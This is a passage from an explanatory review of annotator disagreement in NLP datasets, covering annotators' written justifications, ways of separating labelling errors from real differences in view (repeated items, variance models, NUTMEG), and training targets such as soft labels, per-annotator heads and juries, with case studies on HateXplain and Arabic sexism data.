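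Hong and colleagues also found people who gave the same reason for different labels. One premise described an author who began with hunches about what goes wrong in managing agencies, and the hypothesis was that these hunches weren't realistic. Of four LiveNLI annotators, three chose contradiction and one chose neutral. Two of the three thought the hunches were probably realistic, given what the author knew or the available evidence. The third wrote only that the text didn't describe the hunches as unrealistic, and the annotator who chose neutral made almost the same point. These last two agreed about the text but differed over how to label a claim it leaves open. Guidelines could settle that difference by prescribing "neutral" for such claims, which would change the 3–1 vote to 2–2.

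Justifications can thus show that a majority is weaker than it seems, and can also make disagreement look smaller. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators per language wrote down what Reddit comments implied and then answered questions about the implied claim, such as whom it targeted. One comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to the country's turn towards Islam. One annotator named President Erdogan as the target, another named his government, and the third recorded harm to Muslim Turks. On review, all three answers were accepted as correct.

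Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments in this way. The annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Agreement on the implied claim as a whole rose from 4% to 43%. These were favourable cases, because all three annotators had already agreed that each comment had a toxic implication. The annotators also classified their own disagreements, and people may prefer to call a difference compatible rather than admit a mistake.

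### How to ask

The quickest way to collect reasons is to have annotators highlight the words that led them to a label. But people can highlight the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* describes two annotators who both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One thought that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other thought that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

Highlighting is also hard to do consistently in long texts. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two human-rights lawyers to mark the facts relevant to each alleged violation in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The lawyers' agreement averaged a kappa of 0.24, with 0.28 on most allegations but only 0.09 on those that the court's database had left out. They said they needed to know whether an allegation was main or subsidiary, so part of their disagreement came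 from information missing from the task.

Agreement on highlights does not reliably predict agreement on labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels in HateXplain, but 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels in a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians.

Free-text reasons take longer but show how a word led to a label. The instructions matter because people easily fall back on stock phrases that explain little. Jiang and colleagues asked annotators to write at least ten words, refer to specific parts of the sentences and add new information. They told annotators not to call a statement ambiguous without giving its possible meanings. Anyone who chose more than one label had to say when each would apply. They paid $0.60 per item, or $12 to $18 an hour, so each response took two to three minutes.

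A structured form makes answers easier to count. In ToxiREX, the opening questions let annotators skip comments that were clearly harmless or merely rude. For the rest, they wrote the main implied claim in their own words, and it stayed on the screen while they answered the other questions. The software then turned some of those answers into a sentence, such as one saying that a group had behaved badly, and annotators judged whether the comment's author seemed to believe it or want it. A form like this can record only the distinctions its designers thought of, so a free-text box is still useful for knowledge the team didn't expect.

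### How stable a person's reasons are

If annotators explain their labels in a consistent way, a team can use their past justifications to interpret new ones. Hong and colleagues found clear differences between annotators. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on social norms and typical causes in 54% of justifications and another in 16%. In VariErr, one annotator pointed to missing information 44% of the time. These differences arise partly because annotators favour different labels, and justifications for "neutral" usually point to missing information.

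In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested consistency by training a classifier to recognise which of the four VariErr annotators had written a justification. They converted each label and justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part it shared with the item. They trained the classifier on 250 items and tested it on the other 250. From a single justification, it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged 50 justifications by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging helps because the remaining traces of individual items vary and partly cancel out, while the person's habits remain. If those traces are independent, averaging 50 of them makes them about seven times smaller.

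Some of those habits concern writing more than reasoning. Annotators differed in the length of their justifications and in how often they used words like "might". Chen and colleagues could still tell the four people apart after removing the part of the signal that these features predict. They describe the result as a mixture of how people interpret a task and how they write, and they don't claim to have isolated a style of reasoning. The study had only four annotators, so it is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds.

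A team should therefore not infer from one odd justification that an annotator always thinks that way, but a few dozen may reveal a pattern. The result also raises a privacy risk. If 50 justifications are enough to pick out one person among four, replacing names with numbers may not stop someone who has other writing by the same annotators from identifying them.

### When justifications mislead

Asking annotators to justify their own labels, as LiveNLI and VariErr did, avoids the problem of explaining someone else's answer. But the stated reason may not have produced the label, because people may decide on a hunch and find a reason afterwards. A team can test this on a small sample. If an annotator calls a post toxic because of one word, the team can replace the word, mix the new version in with other posts, and see whether the annotator still calls the post toxic.

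Writing a justification may also change the label. In the MicroTalk experiment, people who had to give a reason were more accurate even before they read any counter-argument. This helps when a question has a right answer, but a project that records people's beliefs should store each label before asking for a reason.

A more serious risk is that articulate people gain influence. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest giving less weight to judgments that come with poor evidence or fallacious reasoning, but neither they nor the VariErr study tests whether a team can tell poor reasoning from poor writing. Someone who recognises a slur from experience may write only "this is an insult where I live", while a colleague who has misunderstood the post writes three fluent sentences. Like MicroTalk's readability filter, such weighting could disadvantage people who write in a second language, including annotators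 whom a project recruited for their knowledge.

As a precaution, the team can let annotators write their justifications in their own language or dictate them. Reviewers can judge a short list of the facts each justification relies on instead of its original wording. The team can also use items with known answers to check whether peers accept longer justifications more often. Most importantly, it can respond to a weak justification with a follow-up question instead of automatically reducing the weight of the annotator's vote.

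Annotators may also have a chatbot write their justifications, and some teams generate them with a model to save money. The quality of the text is becoming less of a problem. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues judged only about 60% of GPT-3's explanations both plausible and supportive of the label. *LiTEx* found that newer models wrote explanations closer to human ones when the prompt described the eight kinds of reason, and models have improved since then.

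But generated justifications are more misleading as evidence about annotators when they are better written. A model asked to defend a label will usually produce a plausible reason for it, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button. The annotator who chose entailment for the item about converting people in Asia wrote an explanation about a different subject, which revealed the mistake. A fluent defence of entailment would have hidden it. Generated justifications can suggest interpretations for a team to consider, but the dataset should mark them as generated and keep them separate from what annotators wrote.

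### Training models on justifications

The expense of collecting explanations would be easier to justify if they also improved the training data, but there is little evidence that they do. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3 predict which labels people would find possible, adding explanations to the examples in its prompt didn't help. GPT-3 got 25% of items exactly right without explanations, about the same when it explained its answer afterwards, and 20% when it explained first.

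In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) built two systems to predict each VariErr annotator's labels and generate that person's justifications. Their earlier classifier, which used no justifications, had an F1 score of 70.5 out of 100. The new systems, which add a model trained on the justifications, scored 92.3 and 93.9.

There are good reasons to doubt that the justifications caused this jump. As the researchers describe the two systems, neither classifier learned from the justifications. In one system, the explaining model has no connection through which its training could change the classifier. In the other, the researchers froze the classifier while they trained the explaining model. For at least one system, the training prompts for the explaining model also included the annotator's correct labels. The test set had only 50 items, and Sarumi and colleagues ran no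 significance tests.

Chen and colleagues got much lower scores on the same dataset. They trained a separate version of a small language model on each annotator's labels and justifications, and the best versions matched that person's label 64% of the time. Prompting the same model with 50 of the annotator's past answers and a written profile reached 55%. The results suggest that a model can learn an individual's habits from a few hundred examples, but they don't show what the justifications contributed, because the main comparison includes no model trained on the labels alone.

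Chen and colleagues then tried to make each model imitate its annotator more closely by training it to prefer that annotator's justification to another annotator's for the same label. Another language model, asked which of the four annotators an output most resembled, chose the intended one 33% of the time, up from 30%, while label accuracy fell slightly.

Justifications have a clearer use in checking models. Xu and colleagues compared the passages that influenced their models' predictions with those the lawyers had highlighted. Giving the models the text of the relevant human-rights article raised F1 from about 75 to 81, but their overlap with the lawyers' highlights stayed at a kappa of about 0.1. The models became better at predicting the court's decisions without relying more on the facts the lawyers considered relevant, which a test that used only labels would not have detected.

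## Separating mistakes from real differences

Most datasets don't include the annotators' reasons for their labels, and a team that takes over a dataset can seldom ask for them. If the dataset has annotator-level labels, the team can look for patterns in who disagreed and about what. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and distinguish systematic variation from random variation. Random slips leave no pattern, but someone who understands a word differently will probably disagree again the next time it comes up. Someone who misread the instructions will probably disagree repeatedly too, so a repeated disagreement deserves attention but isn't automatically worth keeping.

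### Repairing the instructions first

A team should rule out unclear instructions before looking for other causes of disagreement. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe doing this for seven datasets they built to compare language models with people. In a pilot for each dataset, all ten annotators labelled about 50 items. The researchers collected the annotators' questions about categories and borderline cases, wrote one answer to each and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset. The pilots supplied only about 6% of all labels, and the whole project cost $4,078, or roughly 8 cents per final label.

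Agreement still varied widely after the repair. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, ranged from 0.39 for a yes-or-no task about disease privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks, but a pilot of 50 items can't rule out gaps in the guidelines. If a gap affects 1% of items, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them, even though about 15 of the 1,500 will be affected. The pilot would need about 300 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would take less work to keep answering questions during the main phase and record which version of the guidelines each label followed.

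Even perfect guidelines would leave many disagreements unexplained. In the privacy task, five people labeled each item with one of two possible answers, and 94% of labels matched at least one of the other four for the same item. A label fails to match only when the other four people all chose the other answer, so the remaining 6% of labels imply a lone dissenter on roughly 31% of items. Each dissenter may have made a mistake or noticed something the others missed.

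Revising guidelines can also exclude what annotators know. Suppose an annotator asks whether a term is a slur, and a project manager who has never heard of it answers no. Once that answer is in the guidelines, even annotators who know the term is a slur have to follow it. Kraus and Kroll similarly warn that rigid rules make it harder to capture the understanding people bring to a task. The manager should define "toxic" for the project but let the annotators interpret the post.

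### Asking the same person twice

A team can measure random slips by having annotators label some items twice. Suppose an annotator randomly slips, giving a label that contradicts their own settled view, on 5% of yes-or-no labels. Their two labels for an item will differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Two annotators who share a view and slip equally often will also disagree 9.5% of the time. If pairs of annotators disagree on 30% of items, slips explain less than a third of that disagreement.

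The repeats should come long enough after the originals that people don't remember their answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. The researchers repeated some pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement on meaning. The annotators probably differed on what counts as two responses meaning the same thing. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check whether people were paying attention.

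Repeated comparisons can also show that disagreement may not reflect real differences. Participants who compared the same pair of chatbot replies twice favoured the same one only 68% of the time. At that rate, even people with identical preferences could disagree on about a third of the comparisons.

Teams often turn such checks into a reliability score. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines each person's agreement with themselves and their average agreement with others. The user chooses how much weight each gets, which can determine whether someone who often dissents scores lower than a less consistent annotator. Suppose one annotator scores 0.9 for self-agreement and 0.3 for agreement with others, while a second scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 0.6. If agreement with others gets 80% of the weight, the first drops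 to 0.42 and the second stays at 0.6. Self-agreement and catch items are therefore better measures for a team that wants to find careless people without penalising unusual views.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. In two datasets of human feedback, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency was biased in one direction, so it didn't cancel out. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. A project should therefore keep the unfiltered version and check whom the filter removed. These findings don't establish that the filtered labels are better.

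### A model of where disagreement comes from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a more systematic way to divide up disagreement. They adapt an approach from survey research and psychological testing, which treats every answer as a true value plus error. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, they write:

Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Y\* is the annotator's underlying tendency to give the correct label, which a function such as the logistic turns into a probability. The other symbols are:

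- μⱼ, the truth about the item, which is the same for everyone;
- βⱼ, item difficulty, such as a sentence with two possible readings;
- ρᵢ, annotator bias, a lasting tendency such as strictness or a lack of medical knowledge;
- σᵢⱼₜ, situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction.

With the logistic function, these effects add on the log-odds scale, so they multiply the odds. Suppose an annotator's odds of labelling an ordinary item correctly are 9 to 1. If a difficult item divides those odds by three and tiredness divides them by three again, they fall to 1 to 1, a 50% chance of a correct label.

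On some tasks, people have different but defensible ideas of the right answer. The model then gives each annotator an individual truth, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it. For example, one person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does. Annotators who depart from the shared reading in similar ways will tend to accept each other's labels. Chew and colleagues call this relational alignment.

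Labels alone can't separate all of these parts. If an item misleads everyone, all the annotators give the same wrong answer, and the effect of the item's difficulty can't be distinguished from its true label. If each person labels an item only once, a stable personal reading can't be distinguished from a momentary slip. Having the same people label the item again solves the second problem but not the first. An ordinary dataset with several annotators can still be used to estimate how much of the variation lies between items and how much between people.

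### What the case study found

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr, whose four annotators judged one another's justifications as well as their own. In their model, the log odds that a judge accepts a label equal a baseline plus separate effects for the item, the judge, the labeller and the judge-labeller pair. The average chance of acceptance was about 90%.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four | Chance of acceptance when this source is one standard deviation less favourable |
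|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% | 76% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% | 78% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% | 86% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% | 89% |

The VariErr data look like a mixture of difficult items and personal differences. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better than one shared truth, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. By their own criterion, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance if truths are individual, but both are much smaller. The judges are the largest source of variance, and some of them may just have been stricter than others. The pair effect is the best sign of shared interpretation, but four of the 16 pairs are people judging their own work, so part of the effect may be self-approval.

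The researchers also modelled errors directly, and the result depended on how they defined an error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, errors varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05).

Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error when errors were defined by consensus, but about a third lower odds when annotators judged their own labels. This suggests that people stood by their readings of items that divided the group. However, both associations follow partly from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so ambiguous items were likely to include departures from consensus, and items were less likely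 to count as ambiguous when annotators rejected their own labels.

The study did not really measure situational noise, because its two "trials" applied two definitions of error to the same labels instead of having people label the same item on two occasions. Four annotators are also too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general. The framework is more useful as a plan for collecting data, because it gives a team reasons to include repeats, have many people label the same items and record when they did so.

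### Giving each group its own true label

Other models estimate the correct labels as well as the causes of disagreement. Dawid and Skene's model estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, such as how often that person calls a toxic post harmless. MACE, from 2013, is simpler and assumes that on each item an annotator either reports the true label or answers carelessly according to a personal habit, such as favouring the first option. Both models allow only one true label per item, so they treat a minority that consistently disagrees with the majority as unreliable and give its labels less weight.

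Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed this assumption. Their model starts from a division of annotators into groups and describes how each label could have arisen:

1. Every group has its own true label for each item. Before seeing any data, the model treats all the possible labels as equally likely.
2. For each item, chance determines whether an annotator answers carefully. The probability of doing so is that person's competence, θ.
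3. A careful annotator reports the group's true label.
4. A careless annotator answers according to a personal habit and may give the true label by luck.

To fit the model, an algorithm searches for the competences and habits that make the observed labels most probable, and estimates each group's true labels at the same time. Annotators who often agree with the rest of their group get higher competence scores, so their labels count for more.

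Suppose three members of a majority group call a post "not toxic" and two members of a minority group call it "toxic". Each annotator answers carefully 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random, so each label is right 90% of the time. A model that assumes one correct label for everyone gives odds of 9³/9², or 9 to 1, in favour of "not toxic". A model that allows each group its own correct label gives odds of 729 to 1 that the majority's is "not toxic" and 81 to 1 that the minority's is "toxic". With one minority annotator instead of two, the odds for the minority's label would be only 9 to 1.

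### How well NUTMEG works

Ivey and colleagues first used artificial data, in which they knew every true label. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups had opposite true labels from none to all, and the rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. Each item received five labels from randomly chosen annotators, so the average annotator supplied about 17 labels.

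As the groups disagreed more, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE still recovered the majority's labels but missed more of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as careless answers rose from 0 to 25%. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A team using MACE could therefore mistake good annotators who disagree with the majority for careless ones.

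The researchers generated these data according to NUTMEG's assumptions, so the results mainly show that the algorithm works when those assumptions hold. Even then, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when true disagreement was very rare, and underestimated it when disagreement was very common. A team that expects few divisive items therefore has reason to be wary of small group differences in NUTMEG's output.

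Small groups also need more labels per item. Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority in a second simulation, where 10% of answers were careless and the minority's true labels were the opposite of the majority's on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for its true labels, though copying the majority's true labels would have scored 80%. When the minority made up 10%, reaching 92% would have taken more than 15 labels per item. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group labels enough items instead of just collecting more labels overall.

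When nobody from a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can estimate the group's label from items on which the other groups gave similar answers. If the minority usually agrees when the majority says "not toxic", NUTMEG will estimate "not toxic" even for a post containing a slur that only the minority would recognise. Teams can turn this feature off, as the researchers did in their test on real data.

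That test used politeness and offensiveness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. The researchers trained models on labels processed by different methods and compared the predictions with ratings from a separate set of annotators. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to each group's ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, which Ivey and colleagues attribute to a lack of systematic differences between the groups.

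In the politeness experiment, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels made separate predictions for each group, while those trained on labels from majority vote or MACE made one prediction for everyone. The improvement may therefore not have come from removing careless answers. A majority vote within each group would have been a fairer comparison, and it is also a simple method for a team to try first.

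### When members of a group disagree

NUTMEG assumes that every careful member of a group gives the same label, which conflicts with Fazelpour and Fleisher's framework. They expect some members of a group to lack its standpoint and some outsiders to have it. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally and present NUTMEG's assumption as a simplification.

Assuming that each group has one true label can erase the knowledge researchers want to keep. Suppose ten women label posts containing a coded slur, and only four of them recognise it. NUTMEG will usually infer that the women's true label is "not toxic" and treat the four who recognised the slur as careless. MACE does the same to a minority of the whole annotator pool.

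The groups in NUTMEG don't have to be demographic. A team that screened its annotators for relevant experience could group them by it. The team could also infer groups from the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this by clustering annotators by how they agree. This requires annotators to have labelled far more of the same items than they do in most projects. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, two annotators who each labelled about 17 of the 500 items would share about half an item on average. To share 20, each would have to label about 100. A cluster may also consist of people who all click the first option, so the team should check it against catch items.

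A team can test whether a grouping of annotators explains their disagreement before using it. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses a measure of polarization that is 0 when an item's ratings have a single peak and approaches 1 when a distant second peak is nearly as high. In one simulated example, a misogynistic comment scores 0.62 over all annotators but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, which suggests that gender accounts for much of the split. The method compares each group's polarization with that of random groups of the same size.

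This measure needs at least three people in each group, so it doesn't work with five labels per item. Pooling labels from many items doesn't solve the problem. Suppose women rate one comment as very toxic and men rate it as harmless, while the reverse is true of another. In the pooled ratings, both groups are half harsh and half lenient, and the gender difference disappears. This may partly explain why studies of average ratings find such small demographic effects, whereas Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that gender and race consistently helped to explain polarization in four datasets of toxic or hateful content. They estimate that 20 annotators per item are usually enough. A team could collect 20 labels for each of 100 sample items, or 2,000 in total, and use the results to decide how to group its annotators.

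### Why people disagree about chatbot replies

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the causes of the disagreement they had found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled the causes in 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, which was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

Length was the most common cause, at 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, an unclear request to 20% and 22%, and errors to 14% and 24%. The percentages overlap because one pair can have several causes. They are also imprecise because the samples are small. If the 24% is based on 100 pairs, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

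One category of disagreement in this study covers mistakes in the chatbots' replies, such as false statements, that some annotators overlooked or considered less serious than others did. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error, but this category includes more than annotation error. An annotator who misses a false statement has arguably made a mistake, while one who notices it and still prefers the reply has a different view of its importance. The study has no category for misclicks or careless answers, so it doesn't estimate how common they are.

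The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies without asking the annotators, which may make the disagreement look more reasonable than it was. Two replies nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader can find a plausible reason even for a random click. Repeating some of the comparisons would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

The remedy depends on why the annotators disagree. If a response contains a factual error, the team can check the claim, tell the annotators what it found and ask them to choose again. If the request was unclear, the team can supply the missing context. If the annotators prefer different lengths, no correction is needed, and recording a single winner would misrepresent their preferences.

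### Matching patterns to remedies

A team can see several of the patterns below only if it has included repeats and catch items. Each pattern suggests a likely cause but doesn't prove it, so the team should check a few examples by hand before changing or removing any labels.

| Pattern in the data | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many annotators ask about the same kind of case or treat it inconsistently | The guidelines are unclear | Rewrite the rule, then have people label the affected items again |
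| People disagree with their own earlier labels about as often as with each other | Slips, tiredness or no settled opinion | Shorten sessions, vary the order of items and collect more labels; don't read the splits as viewpoints |
| One person fails catch items and gives much the same answer to everything | Carelessness | Leave that person's labels out of the training data, but keep the unfiltered file |
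| One person passes the catch items and repeats their own labels, but often disagrees with everyone else | A misread rule or uncommon knowledge | Ask for reasons on a few items before deciding |
| Certain items divide people, with no pattern in who takes which side | The items are ambiguous or lack information | Add context; if the split remains, keep it |
| The same people take the same side on one kind of item | A shared viewpoint, shared knowledge or a shared mistake | Keep the labels separate and find out what these people have in common |
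| Two groups seem to differ, but each item has only a few labels | A real difference or chance | Collect about 20 labels per item on a sample |
| Annotators prefer different replies, and one reply contains a factual error | Some missed the error or cared less about it | Point out the error and ask again; keep any disagreement that remains |

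## Training models on labels that disagree

A team can keep every annotator's label and still discard the disagreement when it trains a model. Training compares the model's prediction for each item with a target, and the choice of target determines what the model can learn from a post that two of five annotators call toxic. Every target that preserves disagreement also preserves labeling mistakes, so the team should remove the errors it can find before training.

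### What a 3–2 vote can teach a model

With a majority label, the target for the 3–2 post is "not toxic", and with an average it is 0.4. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 40% "toxic" and 60% "not toxic".

On a yes-or-no question, the average and the soft label contain the same information, but on a scale with more than two points they don't. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 average 2.6, and so do ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Only the soft label shows that the first group of annotators disagreed more.

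None of these targets records who gave which label. A multi-annotator model keeps that information by making a separate prediction for each annotator. Jury learning also lets whoever runs the system pick a panel, and the model predicts how its members would vote.

| Target | What the 3–2 post teaches | What the dataset must contain | What the model can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Not toxic" | One label per post | That anyone disagreed |
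| Average | 0.4 | One number per post | On a longer scale, whether people split or all chose the middle |
| Soft label | 40% "toxic" | Vote counts | Who voted which way |
| One prediction per annotator | Which two say "toxic" | Annotator-level labels, with many per person | The views of people who labelled very little |
| Jury | The same, with a verdict that depends on the panel | Annotator-level labels and information about the annotators | The views of people missing from the pool |

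### The loss on the 3–2 post

Classifiers usually learn by lowering their cross-entropy loss. For a single label, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label. For a soft label, it is the average of −ln *p* over the possible answers, weighted by the share of annotators who chose each. The table compares a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 5% with one that gives it 40%.

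| | Model predicts 5% "toxic" | Model predicts 40% "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against the majority label | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| Loss against the soft label | 0.4 × 3.00 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.23 | 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.67 |

The model that is almost certain has the lower loss against the majority label, but the model that matches the annotators has the lower loss against the soft label. The lowest possible loss against the soft label is 0.67, which a model reaches only by predicting exactly 40%.

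A team can get the same effect without calculating soft labels by training on each of the five labels as a separate example. The average loss for the 5% model is (3 × 0.05 + 2 × 3.00)/5, which is again 1.23. The only difference is that posts with more labels have more weight in the loss.

The gap between the two targets is usually smaller in practice, because a model learns from many similar posts whose votes come out differently. Suppose every annotator has a 40% chance of calling a certain kind of post toxic. Panels of five will produce a "toxic" majority 32% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns to predict about 32% instead of 40%. The proportional reduction is larger when the minority is smaller. If each annotator has a 20% chance of calling the post toxic, only 6% of the majority labels will be "toxic".

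### Predicting each annotator and choosing a panel

In 2013, Cohn and Specia treated predicting each annotator's labels as a separate but related task. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did the same in 2022 with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In such a model, as Xu and Jurgens describe it, a shared encoder turns the post into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator, called a head, turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Each label trains the shared encoder and the head of the annotator who gave it. The loss leaves out annotators who didn't label the post.

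Suppose the heads for the five annotators give "toxic" probabilities of 5%, 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%. The average loss is only 0.05 because each head's prediction is close to its own annotator's label. The average prediction is 41%, close to the 40% of annotators who chose "toxic". A soft-label model can't get its average loss below 0.67 on this post because it makes a single prediction for all five annotators.

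A model with a separate head for each annotator needs many labels from each one, and most crowdworkers don't supply that many. Other models therefore represent each annotator by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and feed it into one shared predictor together with the post. Xu and Jurgens report that this approach can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each.

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. Their model predicts each annotator's label from embeddings of the post, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. Suppose 20% of the annotators have moderated forums where a slur was common, and the model gives each of them a 90% chance of calling a post toxic and everyone else a 10% chance. A jury that mirrors the pool has an expected "toxic" share of 26%. If three of five seats go to former moderators, the expected share rises to 58%, and a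 platform that removes posts above 50% would take it down.

The platform can change the panel without retraining the model, and outsiders can see and contest the platform's choice. But the jurors' judgments are only predictions. Choosing a panel by demographic group also has the same weakness as recruiting annotators that way, because not every member of a group has the relevant knowledge.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

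Muhumuza and colleagues compared three of these targets on HateXplain, where each post has three labels. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on majority labels, on soft labels, and on individual annotators' labels, with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the predictions of the 106 heads to get one answer per post.

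| | Majority label | Soft label | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The last row covers posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called offensive, with no vote for "normal". These make up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set. Few of the splits look like misreadings, because the words annotators highlighted overlapped about as much between pairs who disagreed about the label as between pairs who agreed (an average of 0.59 and 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1). People probably drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

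Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair the damage, so projects should change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the two categories with a graded scale of harm. Their accuracy figures don't establish this, because they scored every model against the majority label and so counted a model as wrong when it correctly predicted the dissenter's view. The fall in accuracy on disputed posts is also largely a result of this scoring method. One of the three annotators, picked at random, would match the majority on every unanimous post but on only 67% of posts with a 2–1 vote. That drop of 33 points is larger than the models' drop of 22 to 28 points.

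When the model trained on majority labels got these split items wrong, its confidence in the wrong answer averaged 71%, although at most one of the three annotators had chosen that answer. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

The low confidence of the 106 heads is harder to interpret. Averaging many differing predictions lowers confidence whether or not the heads have learned who disagrees about what. Muhumuza and colleagues also report confidence only for errors, so a model that was unsure of everything would look equally good. They acknowledge that averaging merges the views the heads were meant to keep separate. They could not try a jury because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators.

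### Errors that majority labels hide

Researchers can test a model better by comparing its predictions with the actual split among annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this in *What Majority Labels Hide* with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Carelessness explains little of this disagreement, since annotators contradicted their own earlier label on 6.6% of repeated comments, while two annotators of the same dialect disagreed on about 23% of comments.

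Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two small Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and with one head per annotator. The target made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority label, and only a small difference to how well they predicted the share of "sexist" votes. On average, the predicted share was off by 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate heads. Only five of the 16 comparisons with majority labels showed a statistically clear change, and one of those was for the worse.

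Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight, a trade-off that the averages don't show. Soft labels would have this effect if they made the model less confident. Suppose the model raises its predicted probability of sexism from 10% to 20% on two comments. If one of three annotators called the first comment sexist, the error falls from 23 percentage points to 13. If none called the second one sexist, the error rises from 10 points to 20.

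A model that is equally uncertain about every comment hasn't learned which ones people disagree about. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed comment than about a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%. The trained models reached 58% to 67%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 59% to 60%. A team that wants to send divisive posts to human reviewers shouldn't expect training on soft labels to be enough to identify them.

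The study also compared the small models with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that received only a definition of sexism and some labelled examples. Its F1 score against the majority labels was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the better of the small models. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and about half of the small models'. A single coder sorted 245 of the errors. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modest dress as sexist, including 23 comments that all three annotators had considered not sexist. The small models missed many statements about women's proper role and generalisations buried in longer comments.

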